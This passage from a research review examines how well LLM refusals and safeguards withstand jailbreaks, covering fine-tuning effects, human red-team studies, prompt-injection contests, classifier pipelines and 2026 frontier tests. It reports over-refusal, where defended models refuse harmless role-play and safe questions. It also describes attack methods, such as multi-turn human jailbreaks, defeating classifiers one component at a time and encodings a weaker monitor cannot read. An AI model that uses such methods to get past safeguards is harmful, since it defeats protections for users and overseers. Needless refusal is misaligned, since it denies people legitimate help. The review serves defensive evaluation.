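Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training objective affects how much refusals weaken. They fine-tuned several open models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tested them against five jailbreaks that were not in the training data, including DAN and a one-line instruction to play an unrestricted assistant.

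The table gives the average ASR over all the jailbreaks and amounts of training on Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | How it trains the model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Raises the probability of the correct answer | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 12.3 ± 1.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | Same, but half the prompts openly ask for bad behaviour | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 11.8 ± 1.7% |
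| DPO | Favours a good answer over a bad one | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 12.3 ± 1.8% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Labels the prompt, for example as safe | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 12.3 ± 1.8% |
| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison of answers | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.9 ± 1.8% |
| KL-regularised | Penalises moving away from the original model | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 12.0 ± 1.8% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters little at first but becomes a main influence on robustness as training continues. With DAN on the mathematics model, ASRs were similar across objectives up to 50,000 tokens of training. They then rose most under supervised fine-tuning and DPO and were lowest under ORPO. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an average ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting had an average ASR of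 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

The averages give only limited support for this conclusion. On law, the six objectives are indistinguishable. On mathematics, the KL penalty has the highest ASR, even though the researchers credit it with limiting vulnerability, and supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest. Averaging over small and large amounts of training may hide differences that appear only with more training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because DPO and ORPO received examples of unsafe answers to avoid and supervised fine-tuning did not. The study is better evidence that robustness needs retesting after fine-tuning than that any one objective preserves it.

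### The cost to harmless role-play

A model trained to resist role-play may start refusing harmless requests from novelists, game players and teachers. The closest common test for this uses WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model did not answer before and after training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
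|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 0.8% → 2.1% | 1.6% → 6.4% |
| AdvGame | 0% → 5.6% | 1.2% → 30.1% |
| Persona-invariant training | 1.0% → 2.8% | 12.9% → 21.9% |

The rows come from different papers, and the starting values for Llama show that the papers measured refusals differently, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Every method made both models refuse more harmless prompts, and the increase was larger for Llama than for Qwen each time. AdvGame's Llama defender refused 30% of these prompts yet gained little protection against role-play, since the DAN collection still succeeded 42% of the time.

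Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal states instead of its prompts during training. It almost eliminated harmful answers on Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of questions the model answered on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Only Li and colleagues tested harmless role-play directly. They used CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark that scores how consistently and engagingly a model plays a character. After persona-invariant training, none of its three summary scores fell by more than 0.06 points from starting values between 2.7 and 3.6, so the training seems to leave ordinary character acting intact. But these scores measure the quality of the acting, not how often the model refuses a scene. The hard cases are stories with dark but harmless content, such as a murderer's confession in a crime novel, and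 none of these studies reports a refusal rate for them.

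## Human testers and deployed systems

Most of the attacks covered so far come from software or stored lists of prompts. A skilled person can read a refusal, guess what caused it and steer the conversation around it. Deployed systems also have safeguards that a test of a single open model leaves out, such as separate classifiers and account bans. The evidence on human testing and deployed systems is harder to check because testers and companies publish much less of it.

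### Conversations with four defended models

In 2024, researchers usually tested defences with automated attacks that sent a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked whether defences that survived such tests would also survive a conversation. The team, mostly from the company Scale AI, had experienced testers attack four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B:

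- RR is the released Circuit Breakers model.
- LAT uses latent adversarial training.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.
- Cygnet is a closed system from the company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking.

The testers had only a chat window. Up to three people in turn tried each of 240 HarmBench requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes and knew nothing of the others' attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful. The table compares the testers with six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN.

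| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

(The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt.)

The automated results also put the defences in the wrong order. Cygnet looked safer than RR, but the human testers broke it more often. On DERTA, the six attacks combined succeeded on almost twice as many requests as the best one alone, so different attacks worked on different requests. Even the human testers' success rates are not upper limits, because Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against Circuit Breakers.

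Human skill explains only part of the gap. About 92% of the successful conversations needed more than one message, while every automated attack had only one. Later automated attacks that use several turns, such as ActorBreaker, have also done well against defences. The testers also adapted to each defence. Some worked out which words made RR produce gibberish and avoided them, and one found that a favourite tactic against Cygnet hardly ever worked on LAT. The automated attacks ran with default settings. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer could produce role-play because they start from hand-written jailbreaks, but none of the automated attacks was a trained attack generator.

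The study does not count role-play separately. Testers labelled each success with one main tactic, and role-play falls under "request framing", which also covers hypothetical questions, urgent situations and emotional appeals. The published chart of tactics suggests that request framing was the main tactic in at most 13% of the 685 successes. This figure could understate how often testers used a persona, since many conversations combined tactics. Several testers wrote that fiction, normally one of their most reliable methods, worked less well on these defences. However, asking Cygnet to play certain characters produced some successes.

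The released dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations. The team removed other successful conversations that had sensitive content, including many about biology, chemistry and hacking. The dataset also leaves out the models' answers.

The testers also complained of unhelpful responses, which attack success rates do not measure. One said that a harmless question about what doctors do could end in gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned disease. Another described all the defended models as too safe to be worth using. The defences date from 2024 and protect a small model, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study's lasting contribution is its evidence that defences that stop most single-message attacks can still fail often against people.

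### A competition with more than 500 participants

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote text meant to divert an AI agent from its task. The results therefore concern prompt injection, not refusals of harmful requests.

The researchers could compare people with their automated search attack in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. Much of the human advantage came from having many participants. Of the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have raised its success rate considerably.

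The participants knew less than the automated attacker. The models were given false names, and participants did not know whether a defence was in place, although they could see the agent's reasoning and actions. The scoring also influenced what they wrote, because each successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. A long story with characters would have lowered the score, so the competition does not reliably show how often people would choose role-play.

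The researchers recorded failed submissions as well as successful ones, which is unusual in human testing. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The success rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models in that challenge. Since the filter can only block text, the increase probably reflects who took part or how much practice they had. Success per submission is therefore an unreliable measure of a defence's effect unless organisers assign participants to conditions at random.

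### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading developers to test their safeguards before and after release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same model. They found one for every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards, so these attacks reduced quality little compared with some other jailbreaks.

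The effort required varied greatly. The table combines the report's main comparison with two others from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of the AISI team.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
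| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the source of AISI's widely quoted 40-fold increase. It compares only two systems, and Davies calls time a rough measure. The testers used an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to invent one for the second, so part of the increase reflects the difference between copying an attack and discovering one. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might again need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness.

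AISI attributes the progress mainly to investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. Its statistical evidence comes from a public competition on attacking AI agents, in which more capable models were only slightly more robust. Scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness across models (R² = 0.097).

The second row of the table is stronger evidence for this view. The model is the same in both cases, so its general capability cannot explain why one kind of request took 30 times as long. Developers had added protection specifically against biological misuse. AISI accepts that the difference may also arise partly because dangerous biology is easier to separate from legitimate questions than other kinds of harm. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who can converse with the model in an encoding that it can read but a weaker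 monitoring model cannot.

These figures cannot show whether role-play or a trained attack generator would have worked as well. AISI reports how much time and expertise the attacks took but does not publish the prompts.

### Classifiers around the model

One of the safeguards that AISI credits is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check both the user's input and the main model's output against written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A jailbreak then has to get past the input check, get the main model to answer, and produce an answer that the output check does not flag as harmful.

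According to *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's original evaluation of this system focused on human testing. McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks on their own open pipeline, which was inspired by Anthropic's. On a set of clearly harmful requests, a persuasion attack succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack that defeated the components one at a time succeeded 71% of the time. A 0% success rate can therefore reflect an attack that was not designed for the defence. The open pipeline used smaller models, so these results do not show that Anthropic's version would fail as often. The second attack depended on learning which component had blocked each prompt, and McKenzie and colleagues say the interface to Claude Opus 4 revealed this. A developer could make such attacks harder by returning the same message whichever component blocked the prompt.

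Anthropic published further work on the classifiers in January 2026, which Simon Willison, a software developer, discussed after Claude Fable 5 launched that June. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as high-risk, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Tests of Fable 5 therefore have to record which model wrote each answer, or they may count an attack as successful against Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered.

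Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced a bypass that used several AI agents working together. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

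Both sides could be right if they mean different things by "jailbreak". A prompt that gets one forbidden answer is a jailbreak in the usual sense, but it is not universal, and the answer may not be dangerous. Anthropic later proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, developed with outside partners. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle if someone other than the developer could see the evidence and apply the scale.

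### Tests of frontier models in 2026

The new scale appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but testers may have found less severe ones. The card's summary gives no attack success rate for role-play or for trained attack generators.

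Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it handled harmful requests in longer conversations about as well as Mythos 5. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved its handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations, so a company that builds on the model without similar instructions may get weaker protection.

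Two outside tests from the same summer allow more comparison. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successful attacks revised their prompts over repeated attempts. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success.

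*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for less than $300. These results agree with AISI's finding that robustness differs widely between developers, even among models released at about the same time. Like AISI's longest times, they concern the areas that developers defend most heavily, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects.

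Trained attackers are clearly in use against deployed models, but few public figures show how often they overcome refusals. Most of OpenAI's published results for GPT-Red concern prompt injection. A guest on a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described training attackers with reinforcement learning and jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems. Comparing trained attacks with role-play would require the share of harmful requests that each gets the same deployed model to fulfill, and neither account gives those figures.

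### Missing prompts and missing failures

Publishing a jailbreak that works would help attackers, so developers and testers have a good reason to keep it private. But outsiders then can't rerun the attack, check how harmful the answers were, or tell whether a later version of the model fixed the weakness. They also can't tell what mix of attacks the testers used, since a thousand hours of testing could include many personas and trained generators or none at all.

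Another problem is that records of successful attempts alone don't show how often a tactic works. If a persona appears in ten successful conversations, testers may have tried it 12 times or 500 times, so its success rate could be 83% or 2%. The same applies to the tactics in Li and colleagues' dataset, which contains only successes. In the prompt-injection competition, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, but only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that participants eventually defeated every challenge, so a list of broken systems would include both without showing this difference.

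A test with no successes has limits that are easier to calculate. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

exp(−rT)

For T = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when r is 0.003, or about one discovery every 330 hours. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours is therefore good evidence against higher rates, but not against lower ones. It is still compatible with the public later making as many as 30 discoveries in 10,000 hours of similar attempts.

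The calculation unrealistically treats every hour as equal. People choose whether to join a bug bounty or a competition, and the most capable attackers may prefer to keep their methods or sell them elsewhere. Testers may also lack subject knowledge. Li and colleagues asked testers to recover biological knowledge that another defence was meant to remove from a model, and the testers struggled to succeed within 30 minutes because they had no technical training in the field. McKenzie and colleagues consider time-limited human testing a reasonable stand-in for attackers of low or medium skill, but warn that it could severely overestimate security against more skilled ones.

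Tests without account bans can also overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve against a live service. Li and colleagues set no limit on the number of messages, whereas a company can block an account after a few suspicious ones. An expert who needs seven hours to develop a jailbreak might lose many accounts along the way, and an investigator might notice the pattern. To measure the difference, testers would have to attack through normal accounts with monitoring switched on, and report how many accounts they lost as well as how many refusals they overcame. Account bans don't protect open-weight models, because users can run them on their own machines, switch off any separate classifier and cheaply remove the trained refusals.
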